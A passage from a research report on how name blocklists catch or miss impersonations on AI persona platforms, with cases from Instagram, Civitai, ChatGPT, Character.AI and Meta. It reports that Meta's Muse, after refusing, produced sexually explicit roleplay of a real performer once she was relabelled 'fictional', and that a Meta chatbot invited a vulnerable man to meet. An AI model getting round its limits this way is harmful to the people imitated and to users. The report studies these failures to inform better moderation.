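Liu and colleagues found a gradual decline in registrations of matching names, not the jump after 90 days that would be expected if dishonest applicants had waited for the warnings to stop. Trade mark owners disputed 0.24% of the matching names that other people registered during the warning period, and 0.13% of those registered in the following 90 days.

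There is less evidence on whether the warnings pushed people towards misspellings. The researchers generated variants of a quarter of the listed trade marks and looked for them under the new endings. The table covers registrations by people who were not the trade mark owner and did not use a privacy service to hide their identity.

| Type of name | Share of all names generated | Share of registrations |
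|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.5% | 15.4% |
| Plural | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| One letter missing | 11.1% | 23.8% |
| Two letters swapped | 11.4% | 9.6% |
| Neighbouring key | 53.1% | 44.7% |
| One letter doubled | 12.4% | 3.0% |

Exact matches were about ten times as common as if people had picked from the generated names at random. People evidently still wanted the plain name, although some must have wanted it as an ordinary word. Some of the misspellings are also coincidences. Liu and colleagues did not compare the number of misspellings before and after the warnings began, so we can't tell from the table whether anyone switched to misspelled names. They also tested only two added words, "cheap" and "buy", which leaves out most combosquatting.

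Some trade mark owners wanted the warnings to cover misspellings. The review found little support for this, because owners had disputed only 86 of about 786,000 registered misspellings, or 0.01%. Covering misspellings would have meant warning many more people whose registrations no owner had challenged, and registries and registrars would have had to pay for new software and staff. But owners may have overlooked some harmful misspellings, since the free notices they received covered only exact matches.

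An ICANN working group on trade mark protections received these findings in a presentation, *TMCH Review* (2017). The group finished this part of its work in 2020 and kept exact matching because proposals to widen the rule lacked broad support.

Some registries sell a stronger service that blocks everyone else from registering a name. GlobalBlock+, for example, covers the exact spelling and versions with lookalike characters across hundreds of domain endings. People can still register the name with an added word or under an ending the service doesn't cover. Liu and colleagues had no data on how many trade mark owners used blocking services, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of abuse before and after a brand joined one.

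Persona creators have less reason than domain applicants to stop when warned, because an applicant warned about someone else's trade mark would be paying for a name that could get them sued.

### Restricted hashtags on Instagram

In 2012 journalists drew attention to online communities that presented eating disorders as a lifestyle. Instagram responded by removing some of their hashtags from search and adding warnings to others. Before this, members had mostly used standard spellings such as "proana" (short for pro-anorexia) and "thighgap".

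In *#thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to see what members did after tags were restricted. They found an average of about 40 spelling variants for each of 17 restricted tags, and the variants became more complex over time. The one in the paper's title is two edits from "thighgap", making it 78% similar, so a fuzzy match with an 85% threshold would miss it. A simpler variant, "proanaa", scores 86% and contains the original term, so either fuzzy matching or a search inside longer words would catch it.

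Posts with the variant tags had 15–30% higher participation and support. They also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the larger community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016).

The university presented this as evidence that the ban had made matters worse, but the people who learned the new spellings were probably already the most committed members. If casual members left and committed ones stayed, the average post would become more extreme even if nobody's behaviour changed. Instagram was also growing rapidly, so the number of variants could have increased without a ban. Comparing these tags with similar ones that Instagram had not banned would help to separate these explanations.

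*Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes some users who later avoided hashtags and other textual clues altogether, which left a word blocklist with nothing to match. Describing a person without using their name has the same effect on a persona platform.

Other research suggests that moderation can still help. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on X, Reddit and TikTok. It found that platforms with weaker moderation, such as X, allowed toxic groups to form and amplify pro-anorexia messages. But the platforms also differ in their users and design, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blocking particular words.

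Chancellor suggested leaving the terms searchable but showing links to help organisations first, or offering recovery-related terms in the search box. Similarly, a persona platform that allows parody could show official and clearly labelled personas first when users search for "Taylor Swift", so that creators of permitted parodies would have no reason to disguise the name.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

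Many of the models on Civitai are small add-ons called LoRAs, which teach a general image generator to reproduce a particular face, character or style. According to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), Civitai used to allow models of real people but prohibited sexual or suggestive pictures of them. The paper reports nearly 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, 96% of them women. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reports a similar number, 33,804, or 15% of the Civitai models surveyed.

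The site tightened its rules in stages, and in August 2024 it barred users from offering payment for images or models of real people. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 paid requests from October 2023 to January 2025, of which 323 asked for a real person's likeness. Such requests continued after the rule changed, but the paper does not give separate totals for before and after the change, so it is unclear whether the rule reduced them.

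The remaining requests may be due more to weak enforcement than to clever evasion. Civitai attached a notice to requests it recognised as involving real people. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 86% of non-explicit requests for real people, but on only 14 of 24 explicit ones (58%).

In April 2025 Civitai stopped users from earning money from content about real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May it banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025) includes a note welcoming the change.

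### Where the banned models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. By July 2025 users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models. Hundreds of people had joined a channel on Discord, a chat service, to organise the copying, and some shared software that uploaded models in batches.

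On Civitai, a model's name was almost always the person's name. On Hugging Face, uploaders chose names like "LORA" and "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. The uploaders did not need misspellings, because a separate website let people look up each model by its old name, old link or digital fingerprint.

Moderators could also have used that fingerprint to find the copies. It is a code calculated from a file's contents, so it stays the same when someone renames the file. Hugging Face could have compared its files with a list of fingerprints from Civitai, although an uploader could defeat this check by changing the file slightly. On a persona platform, moderators could find copies by comparing texts.

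Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that a few accounts seemed to have uploaded many of the celebrity models. After Transformer sent Hugging Face links to the models, the company removed some of them but did not ban the accounts.

Some banned models were still available in 2026. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) identified 23,947 harmful image models on eight sites, using data up to May 2026. Civitai had removed 997 of these, but people could still reach them through an archive site. The 997 made up 12% of the harmful models on the archive and about 4% of all those in the study. They included other banned material, such as sexual and violent models, and the researchers did not report how many depicted real people.

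Across all eight sites, Wang and colleagues classed 935 models as imitations of real people. The two studies used different methods, so this doesn't show that the number had fallen from about 34,000. Wang and colleagues searched for 99 terms such as "NSFW" and "nudify", so they would probably have missed a model called "Test model" with a blank description. Descriptions were missing or empty in 80% of the Hugging Face folders that stored files for the archive.

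Wang and colleagues found disguised spellings in only 66 model names. The examples they give are sexual and violent terms, such as "CR1M3" for "crime", not people's names. The Civitai case therefore provides good evidence that users removed people's names, but almost no evidence that they misspelled them.

The researchers also described a mass migration to the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai announced stricter content rules. It can't have been a response to the complete ban on real people, which came a month later. It also may not have been a migration of users, because the archive consists entirely of entries copied from other sites, and a single bulk import could have caused the same jump. The number of new harmful models on Civitai itself barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

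A few users have used blocked terms to keep others from copying their models to other sites. Wang and colleagues found 12 models whose creators had pasted a long list of politically sensitive Chinese phrases into the descriptions. If someone copied one of these models to a site with strict moderation, the phrases could trigger the site's filters and get the copy removed. A persona creator could do the same with protected names, so a platform that scans descriptions should expect some matches unrelated to imitation.

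### Private copies and better tools

Wagner and Cetinic pointed out that Civitai's ban could not remove models that people had already downloaded, and that users could keep sharing them privately. More recently, Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* described how users were learning to make sexual deepfakes in private as the legal consequences of sharing them grew. Counts of public models miss this activity, so a fall in those counts may overstate the effect of a ban.

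Technical progress could also reduce the number of visible models. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's tests of nine leading image tools on the site, seven of which would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Someone who can alter a photograph with a general tool has less need for a model of one particular person. Even if researchers had counted models of real people in the same way before and after the ban, they would have had to separate the ban's effect from that of better general tools.

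### Who gives up and who adapts

Instagram members each had to learn and use the new spellings, while a few Hugging Face uploaders could restore thousands of models for everyone else. Personas are more like the models because they are mostly text that someone can copy and republish within minutes. Even if nine in ten creators gave up after a block, the rest could republish the most popular imitations.

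How creators respond to a block also depends on how their audience finds their work. Instagram users needed a shared term to search for, so they kept the old one recognisable. The people who copied Civitai's models had their own search site, so they could drop the names. Persona creators who rely on a platform's search will probably alter a name but keep it readable, as some did after Character.AI's removals. Those with a fan forum or Discord group can call the persona anything and share a link.

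The extra effort probably discourages casual users. 404 Media expected Civitai's ban to significantly hamper the production of nonconsensual pornography, at least for a time, and its reporter found only about a tenth of the deleted models on Hugging Face. More copies may exist elsewhere, but a user has to know where to look. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, the most active 20% of requesters made about 56% of the requests for real people. If the less active requesters had all given up and the most active had carried on as before, requests would have fallen by about 44%.

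A block might reduce conversations with imitations by much less than it reduces the number of imitations. In Lee and Joseph's sample, a small fraction of Character.AI personas accounted for most interactions. If the most popular personas come from creators determined enough to get around a block, it could remove many little-used imitations while most users keep talking to the ones that remain.

Blocking can also make the remaining imitations harder to report. A woman who searches Hugging Face for her own name won't find a model of herself called "Test model". The generic name also hides the model from people who might have found it by chance, so whether the block helps overall depends on the harm. If a Taylor Swift persona misleads thousands of users, pushing it out of search results prevents much of the damage. If someone makes a persona of a former classmate to share with a few friends,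 the block may hide it only from the classmate.

A persona platform could study these effects better than ICANN's reviewers because it can see the names it rejects. It could record whether each user stops or submits another version, and have a reviewer judge whether the new version depicts the same person. It could also add protected names to the list in random order over several months. Comparing people already on the list with those not yet added would separate the effect of the block from changes in the platform's size or a celebrity's popularity.

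## People wrongly matched because they share a name

A name check can also block people who aren't imitating anyone. A plumber called James Brown may want a persona of himself, and a novelist may give a detective the same name as a real newsreader. Persona platforms don't seem to have published figures on such mistakes, but similar ones are well documented in credit reports, ChatGPT and Facebook.

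### A car buyer and the sanctions list

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in California. The dealer ordered his credit report from TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit agencies. The report carried an alert that his name matched one on the Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people under sanctions. The salesman refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name, according to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021).

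TransUnion had launched these alerts in 2002. Outside software compared only a consumer's first and last names with those on the list. The dealer had also supplied Ramirez's birth date, Social Security number and address, according to Plaintiff Magazine. The credit report itself gave his birth year as 1976, but the two sanctioned men were Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, born in the 1960s.

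These details and the error rates below come from the appeals court's opinion, which TransUnion (2020) filed with the Supreme Court. The software originally accepted similar names, and it matched Sandra Cortez, born in 1944, with Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. After Cortez won a lawsuit, TransUnion required identical names, and its false positive rate fell from about 5% to about 0.5%. If these are shares of all the consumers it checked, the stricter rule would still wrongly flag about 5,000 people in every million. TransUnion presented no data showing that any of its alerts were correct.

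Error rates for sanctions screening depend heavily on who is being checked. TransUnion checked ordinary consumers, while the data from Smith and colleagues was pre-filtered. TransUnion's 0.5% rate is therefore probably a better guide than the 62% from Smith and colleagues for a platform where most creators are innocent. A list of celebrities would give a different rate, though.

Treasury officials warned TransUnion in October 2010 that a product without basic checks could harm innocent consumers. Other companies continued to face similar complaints. In a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, a home buyer alleged that a credit report for his 2019 mortgage application confused him with a sanctioned man in Mexico whose name, birth date and address were very different from his.

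### What the Supreme Court decided

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whom TransUnion had flagged and who had requested their credit files between January and July 2011. The group left out flagged people who had not requested their files in that period. A jury awarded the group more than $60 million, which the appeals court cut to about $40 million.

The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could seek damages in federal court. The majority compared their injury to defamation. It found no concrete harm to the other 6,332, whose alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files during those months, and compared these alerts to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer. TransUnion later agreed to pay $9 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *TransUnion Reaches $9 Million Deal in Terrorist Watch List Suit* (2022).

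The majority assumed, without deciding, that TransUnion had failed to follow the reasonable procedures the law requires, so the ruling doesn't establish how accurate a name check must be. But its distinction between private and public mistakes is useful for a persona platform. If the platform wrongly rejects a name on the creation page, only the creator sees the mistake. If it wrongly removes someone's persona for impersonation and posts a public notice saying so, the mistake could damage that person's reputation.

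### Six names that ChatGPT would not write

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it tried to write "David Mayer". They soon found that the names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*.

Some of these people had complained about false statements. TechSpot reported that Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT wrongly stated that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had been the whistleblower. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology ethics at Oxford, said legal risk might explain some of the blocks, according to the Deccan Herald.

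OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake and that it was working on a fix. ChatGPT could write the name again less than a day later, according to ZME Science, but the other five names still caused errors.

The block seems to have applied only to exact matches in ChatGPT's answers. IFLScience found that ChatGPT would write "David Meyer" and other spellings normally. Typing a blocked name backwards and asking ChatGPT to reverse it didn't get around the block, presumably because the answer would still have contained the name. The block also applied only to the consumer apps, not to the service that software developers use (Willison, 2024, *3rd December 2024*).

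An exact match can't distinguish one Brian Hood from another, and ZME Science described the name as very common. Any Brian Hood who asked ChatGPT to write a cover letter would probably have got an error when it reached his signature. A novelist with a character called David Faber would have had the same problem. Nobody seems to have counted how many people this affected. Someone who wanted to spread gossip about the mayor could probably have avoided the block by writing "Bryan Hood".

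The block also caused problems for people on the list. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, the law professor Turley (2024) complained that people who tried to research him had received errors for more than a year. The filter blocked true statements about him as well as false ones.

### The other Mark Zuckerberg

Mark S. Zuckerberg, a bankruptcy lawyer in Indiana for nearly four decades, says that Meta disabled his law firm's page five times and his personal page four times in eight years (Fortune, 2025). Meta staff allegedly accused him of "impersonating a celebrity" and not using an "authentic name", according to court documents cited in NewsNation's *Indiana lawyer Mark Zuckerberg to sue Facebook*.

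Mark Zuckerberg, who shares his name with Meta's chief executive, sued Meta in September 2025 for negligence and breach of contract. Business Today's *Mark Zuckerberg is suing Meta* (2025) reported that he had sent the company proof of his identity, including photo ID and credit cards. He had also spent about $11,000 on adverts for his practice.

Meta then restored his account, admitted disabling it by mistake, and said it was trying to prevent similar errors, according to *Indiana Lawyer Named Mark Zuckerberg Sues Meta Over Repeated Facebook Takedowns*, Particle.news' summary of news reports. He continued the lawsuit to seek repayment and safeguards. No ruling or settlement seems to have been reported since then.

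It is unclear from the reports whether software, user complaints or Meta's staff started each suspension. But if Meta accepted his documents after the early suspensions, it either didn't record the result or didn't check it before the next one.

### Looking beyond the name

Research on software packages shows how much extra information can help. Packages are ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as npm and PyPI. Attackers upload malicious packages with names similar to those of popular packages, but many harmless packages have similar names too.

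Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025), in *ConfuGuard*, examined a random sample of software packages that an earlier study had flagged by name but not identified as malware. Of the 601 they could still access, they judged 464 (77%) harmless and the other 137 likely attacks that had not yet become active. They then built a filter that used metadata, such as a package's description, update history and maintainers. One rule cleared packages that had a different purpose from the popular package they resembled in name. Another cleared packages whose names were clearly meant to be distinct, such as "catplotlib", which differs by one letter from the charting package matplotlib.

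The paper reports that the false positive rate fell from 77% to 13%, but both percentages include some suspected attacks in their totals. The name-only method had flagged all 463 harmless packages that the researchers could test, and the new system flagged 72 (16%). However, the new system also cleared 56 of the 136 suspected inactive attacks it could test, and it missed about one in eight of a separate set of 443 known attacks.

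The system did worse on packages from a security company that used it. It wrongly flagged 532 of 1,023 harmless packages (52%), while Typomind, a tool that compares only names, flagged 322 of 934 (34%). This comparison may be unfair to the system, because the company collected the packages while developing and using it, so the data probably contain many of the system's own mistakes. Security analysts also hadn't reviewed some of the packages labelled as harmless.

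*AgentGuard* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also used a package's age, and compared its files and code with those of the package it resembled. The table shows the results on 2,337 packages, mostly from the same company.

| Tool | Information used | Harmless packages wrongly flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typomind | Name | 31% | 69% |
| ConfuGuard | Name and metadata | 49% | 47% |
| AgentGuard | Name, metadata, age and contents | 14% | 36% |

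AgentGuard made fewer mistakes of both kinds, which a platform can't achieve by changing a threshold. But Li and colleagues trained it on packages from the same datasets, which probably gave it an advantage. Their precision figures for the two older tools are also inconsistent with the error rates in the table. On the older research data, they found that Typomind wrongly flagged 16% of harmless packages, whereas Jiang and colleagues reported 100%. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain.

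A persona platform could similarly check whether a persona named "James Brown" has a soul singer's biography and picture or a plumber's price list. Because an imitator could write a misleading description, the platform should give more weight to information that is harder to fake. Li and colleagues used package age for this reason, and a persona platform could use the age of the creator's account.

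### Who gets flagged

Exact matching flags someone who shares a listed name every time, even if they try again or move to another platform with the same list. Most people are never flagged, so a false positive rate of 0.5% doesn't mean that everyone has a one in 200 chance of being flagged.

People with common names are therefore at greater risk, especially in countries where a few surnames are widespread. About a fifth of South Koreans have the surname Kim. K-pop performers were the largest group of real people in Lee and Joseph's data on Character.AI, so a blocklist would probably contain many Korean names. It might include Kim Tae-hyung, the BTS singer known as V. His name differs by one letter from Kim Tae-hyun, another Korean name. With spaces and hyphens removed, the two are 91% similar, so a fuzzy match with an 85% threshold would flag people with either name.

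Matching only first and last names can make wrong matches more likely. Many Spanish speakers have two surnames, and TransUnion's rule ignored the second surnames, which would have helped distinguish Ramirez from the men on the list. In a brief to the Supreme Court, UC Berkeley (2021) argued that the alerts disproportionately affected people of colour and could be especially harmful to non-citizens. The brief supported one side in the case, but its argument is consistent with how the rule worked.

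Fans and parodists use a celebrity's name on purpose, so a check that looks for listed names inside longer ones will flag their personas every time, even where the law and the platform's rules allow them. Fiction writers are more likely to match by accident, particularly if they choose ordinary names to make their characters believable. Expanding the list to protect private individuals as well as celebrities would increase these accidental matches.

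### What a mistake costs

Wrongly blocking a persona usually does its creator little harm. A plumber who shares a name with someone on the blocklist can call his persona "Jim the Plumber" instead. Missing an imitation can do much more harm, for example if someone uses a persona of a classmate for sexual conversations. A platform could reasonably accept many false positives to prevent one such case, especially if users can appeal.

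This argument is strongest when the platform rejects a name before publication and lets the user choose another, and weaker if the platform suspends the account or deletes a persona that people already use. A business may also depend on its owner's name, as the Indiana lawyer's does. According to Jiang and colleagues, one of the security company's customers complained that a false alert about its package had harmed its reputation. The company responded by creating a list of exempt packages, but the list covered only its customers.

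Appeals don't always correct mistakes either. When Ramirez phoned TransUnion, the company repeatedly told him that his file contained no alert. It then sent him a copy of the file that left out the alert, followed by a separate letter that mentioned the match but didn't explain how to dispute it. TransUnion removed the alert only after he consulted a lawyer and wrote to the company.

Many persona creators would probably give up sooner. In the earlier example of a million new personas, the check wrongly flagged 9,800. If one creator in ten appealed, staff would review 980 of those cases and never hear about the other 8,820. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that a filter is accurate.

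### What an appeal would need to establish

The evidence a creator needs depends on why the persona has the listed name.

| Reason for the name | What the creator would need to show |
|---|---|
| It is the creator's own name | Proof of identity, and a persona that depicts the creator |
| The character is fictional | A description, picture and voice that don't point to the listed person |
| It is a parody or fan persona | That the platform's rules allow it and users can tell what it is |
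| The listed person agreed to it | Permission from that person or an authorised representative |

A reviewer would have to read the persona as well as check the user's identity, because a man named Taylor Swift could upload a genuine passport and still make a persona of the singer. Novelists have no document that proves a character is invented, so the reviewer could instead ask several people who don't know about the dispute whom the character depicts.

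The platform also has to tell the creator which name caused the block, or the creator won't know what to dispute. If the list includes private individuals, naming the match could reveal that one of them asked for protection. It would also help imitators work out which spellings the filter catches. A reasonable compromise might be to show the creator which part of the submitted name matched, without identifying the protected person or giving the similarity score.

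A successful appeal should stay on record, so that later scans or complaints don't get the same persona blocked again for the same reason. But the exemption should cover only the version the reviewer approved. Otherwise a plumber named James Brown could win his appeal and then replace the persona's price list with the singer's biography.

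## Reports from platforms that host AI personas

Most reports about persona platforms concern imitations that stayed online until somebody complained, while wrongly blocked creators rarely make the news. The reports can't show how often a check fails, because outsiders don't see the personas it blocks. But they often include the name the creator gave the persona, which is enough to work out whether a name match could have caught it.

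### Personas of dead teenagers

In autumn 2024, the family of Jennifer Ann Crecente discovered a Character.AI persona that used her name and likeness. An ex-boyfriend had murdered her in 2006, when she was 18. Character.AI removed the persona and apologised, according to Harrison Dupré. Exact name matching would probably have stopped the persona if her name had been on the blocklist. But Crecente was a private person who died long before the platform existed, so the company is unlikely to have listed her before the complaint.

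Character.AI had more warning about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user who died by suicide in February 2024 after talking extensively with its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide* (Nolan, 2025) reports that she found a persona based on him in March 2025, and that her lawyers found several more with a simple search of the app. The lawyers said the personas showed his picture, tried to imitate his personality and offered calls in a clone of his voice.

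Harrison Dupré's *Google-Backed Chatbot Platform Caught Hosting AI Impersonations of 14-Year-Old User* describes at least four impersonations of the 14-year-old, each made by a different user. Nolan reports that three had his name and picture and that the fourth was called only "Sewell". Harrison Dupré describes the names as variations, so some of the three may have differed slightly from his full name, but fuzzy matching should have caught small differences.

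The first name alone is much harder to match. After clean-up, "sewell" is six edits from "sewellsetzer", which gives a similarity of 50%. Token set matching would score the pair at 100%, because the only word in the persona's name also appears in the listed one. But it would also score every persona called "Taylor" at 100% against Taylor Swift. If the platform listed "Sewell" separately and searched for it inside longer names, it would also flag a persona of Anna Sewell, who wrote *Black Beauty*.

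The rest of the persona provided better evidence. A face-matching program with a stored photograph of Setzer would have had a good chance of recognising him. One profile described him as "obsessed" with *Game of Thrones* and included a question about whether the user could free him from "C.AI". A language model given both the name and the profile could probably have identified him, because newspapers had covered the lawsuit widely.

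That profile also referred to details of the lawsuit, so its creator must have written or edited it after October 2024. At least one of the imitations therefore got past whatever check Character.AI was running after the company knew his name.

Character.AI removed the personas for violating its terms and told both reporters that it was "constantly adding" to its blocklist to prevent this type of character. It did not say whether Setzer's name had already been on the list. It also said that users create hundreds of thousands of characters a day. If they create 300,000, a check that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate personas would make about 3,000 mistakes daily. This is a good reason to avoid loose matching, but an exact match on a name as rare as Sewell Setzer would wrongly flag very few personas.

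The BBC reported on personas of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers who had died, and a foundation set up in Russell's memory called them a failure of moderation. In December 2024, Futurism found Character.AI personas of the killers in the Columbine and Sandy Hook school shootings, and of young victims of several such attacks. Character.AI removed only some of these after the reporter pointed them out. The killers' names are notorious, so the company could have put them on a blocklist before anyone complained.

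### Altered names after the Harry Potter removals

The clearest examples of altered names on Character.AI involve fictional characters. In late 2024 the company removed many personas based on *Harry Potter* and other Warner Bros. franchises. In *Users Furious as Character.AI Deletes Countless Beloved "Harry Potter" Chatbots* and a follow-up article, Harrison Dupré compared names that had mostly disappeared with names still online. The similarity scores below use edit distance after removing spaces.

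| Mostly removed | Still online | Similarity | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald Weasley | Ron Weasley | 77% | A stored short form |
| Sirius Black | Sirius Orion Black | 69% | Comparing whole words |
| Severus Snape | Husband Snape | 42% | A rule for the surname |
| Harry Potter | The boy who lived | Not meaningful | A stored phrase or a language model |

None of the surviving names would have reached an 85% threshold. A search for "siriusblack" inside longer names would also have failed, because a middle name comes between "sirius" and "black". Token set matching would have caught that name because it contains both listed words.

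Weak matching can't explain everything, though. "Ron Weasley" is the name most readers would use for the character. None of the personas called "Tom Riddle" or based on Dobby the house elf seemed to have been removed, while some "Batman" personas were removed and others weren't. The company's list may have been incomplete, or staff may have removed characters by hand.

Many of the surviving names probably weren't attempts at evasion either. Harrison Dupré published her first article about a day after users began to complain, and "Husband Snape" is a natural title for romantic fan fiction. Some users did find workarounds, such as "the boy who lived", but the articles don't show how many of the altered names were new. Creators had an incentive to bring popular characters back. For example, one deleted Snape persona had 47.3 million chats.

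### Celebrities and younger users on Character.AI

In 2025, two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, tested 50 Character.AI chatbots with accounts registered to children. The chatbots included imitations of the actor Timothée Chalamet, the singer Chappell Roan and the American football player Patrick Mahomes. A simple list of celebrities' names could have found these. But the groups were testing whether the chatbots behaved harmfully towards children and did not sample personas at random, so their results can't be used to estimate how many imitations Character.AI misses.

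Character.AI had already shown that it could recognise at least some celebrity personas. Harrison Dupré's *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People* reported that in early 2025 the platform appeared to block users under 18 from personas of real people such as Elon Musk, Selena Gomez and Billie Eilish, as well as popular fictional characters. She could talk to all the same personas from an adult account.

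The company's terms prohibited impersonation regardless of the user's age. If it could identify these personas well enough to hide them from teenagers, it could presumably have removed them or sent them to a reviewer. It may have considered some of them permissible, or wanted to keep popular characters for adults. It did not answer Harrison Dupré's questions about the restrictions.

She also reported that the company had advertised for trust and safety contractors, apparently to strengthen its moderation. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 Character.AI announced it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a change the company described as setting a precedent for teen safety. This reduced the number of children who could chat with an imitation, but it did not protect the people whom adults' personas imitated.

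### Meta's celebrity chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters reported that dozens of chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp had used the names and likenesses of celebrities, including Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and Anne Hathaway, without permission. Users had made many of them with Meta's tool, but a product leader in the company's generative AI division had made at least three, according to KSL. These included two "parodies" of Swift and a chatbot of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton.

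Swift would be on almost any list of celebrities, so a name check should have flagged both parodies. But Meta allowed celebrity characters that it had labelled as parodies, so a match could only have sent them to a reviewer, who would then have needed to test how they behaved. Despite its label, one of the Swift "parodies" flirted with a Reuters tester and suggested writing a love story together.

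Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the employee had made her chatbots for product testing. However, users had interacted with them more than 10 million times. That figure covers both her celebrity imitations and her invented characters, such as "Lisa @ The Library".

Meta deleted the employee's chatbots shortly after Reuters began testing them. Just before Reuters published its report, Meta also deleted about a dozen celebrity chatbots, only some of which were labelled as parodies. Stone declined to comment on the removals, so it is unclear why Meta deleted the labelled ones if the rules allowed them.

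Reuters also found public chatbots of child celebrities, including the 16-year-old actor Walker Scobell. Meta could have used a name list with dates of birth to reject these automatically, without deciding whether they were parodies. Stone said that Meta's tools should not have produced any pictures of child celebrities, but one of the chatbots had.

A blocklist would probably not have helped in the most serious case Reuters covered that month. A 76-year-old man with cognitive problems died after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot, which had invited him to visit it in New York. The chatbot was a variant of a persona that Meta had developed with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. The danger came from the invitation, which could have been just as harmful from an entirely invented character.

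Meta has since stopped people from creating AI Studio characters, but users can ask its newer products to imitate someone without creating a persona.

### Muse and imitation within a conversation

*No One Is Like This* (Cole, 2026) describes how the adult performer Vanniall tested in November 2026 whether Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, would imitate her. She ran the test because fans had told her that they used chatbots to practise talking to her. She pretended to be a fan and first asked Muse for information about Vanniall and four pictures. Muse found where she was based and how many Instagram followers she had. It also quoted her complaint, from an interview the month before, that Meta restricted real adult performers while Muse could hold sexual conversations.

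She then asked Muse to play her at a fan convention, and it agreed. When she added that the character should never say no, Muse refused. It refused again when she suggested that it look up what the performer normally agreed to in her work, replying that "her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay". But it agreed to create a "fictional" version that Cole describes as identical to the real Vanniall, and the roleplay became sexually explicit.

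Cole wrote in *Way more terrifying than I expected* (2026) that she repeated the experiment on herself and also got disturbing results. 404 Media's investigation found that Muse produced images resembling real women as well as explicit text, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* (2026).

A blocklist had no listing, profile or creation page to check. Vanniall typed her stage name in the conversation, so a message scanner could have found an exact match. But it would have found the same match in her first request for information, which a journalist or fan might also make. A useful check would have to look for both a protected name and a request to speak as that person.

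The fictional version is harder to detect because a user can drop the name after telling the chatbot whom to imitate. A filter that checked only the latest message might find only an invented performer at an invented convention. To detect the imitation, it would need to track the real person mentioned earlier and compare the new character with her.

Muse's refusals referred to Vanniall's consent, so it had evidently identified her as a real person, and a better name list would have added little. The restriction failed when the character was relabelled as fictional, although almost nothing else about her had changed.

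On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account to include that person's likeness in a picture, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). A tag identifies one account, so it was clear whom the user meant. The dispute was over whether Meta should ask people first or leave them to opt out. Three days after the launch, Meta announced that it was withdrawing the feature after criticism from users and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, according to CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026).

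### An AI-made Mia Goth on Instagram

A case from October 2026 shows how an imitation can survive with a nearly exact name, though it involved an Instagram account rather than a chatbot. Days after the actress Mia Goth filed for divorce from Shia LaBeouf, an account called "miagoth_" posted a picture of her in a T-shirt with the words "My ex is my biggest fan". Bryant (2026) reported in *Mia Goth Calls Out Instagram for Allowing AI Images of Her* that the picture was AI-generated and that Goth has no social media accounts. Several news outlets treated the post as her own statement.

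The username is Mia Goth's full name followed by an underscore. Any check that removed punctuation would have found an exact match. But the account described itself as a fan page, so the match alone could not show that the account broke Instagram's rules.

The account also had about one million followers and a blue verification badge, according to AsiaOne's *Mia Goth criticises Meta after AI-manipulated image* (2026). Many people would take the badge as a sign that the account was official. The A.V. Club's *Mia Goth would like to know why Instagram allows AI Mia Goth* linked the problem to Meta's decision to sell verification. If Meta had required a manual review before verifying any account that matched a celebrity's name, a reviewer could at least have asked whether Goth was involved.

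SQUAD, the program Lepipas and colleagues built to detect suspicious accounts, would have had trouble here because it compares an account with the celebrity's own, and Goth doesn't have one. People who stay off social media may therefore be harder to protect with methods that rely on an official profile.

Goth's representatives had filed several complaints and received no response by 13 October, according to The A.V. Club. By 15 October, after the story had spread, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company had removed the account for breaking its terms.

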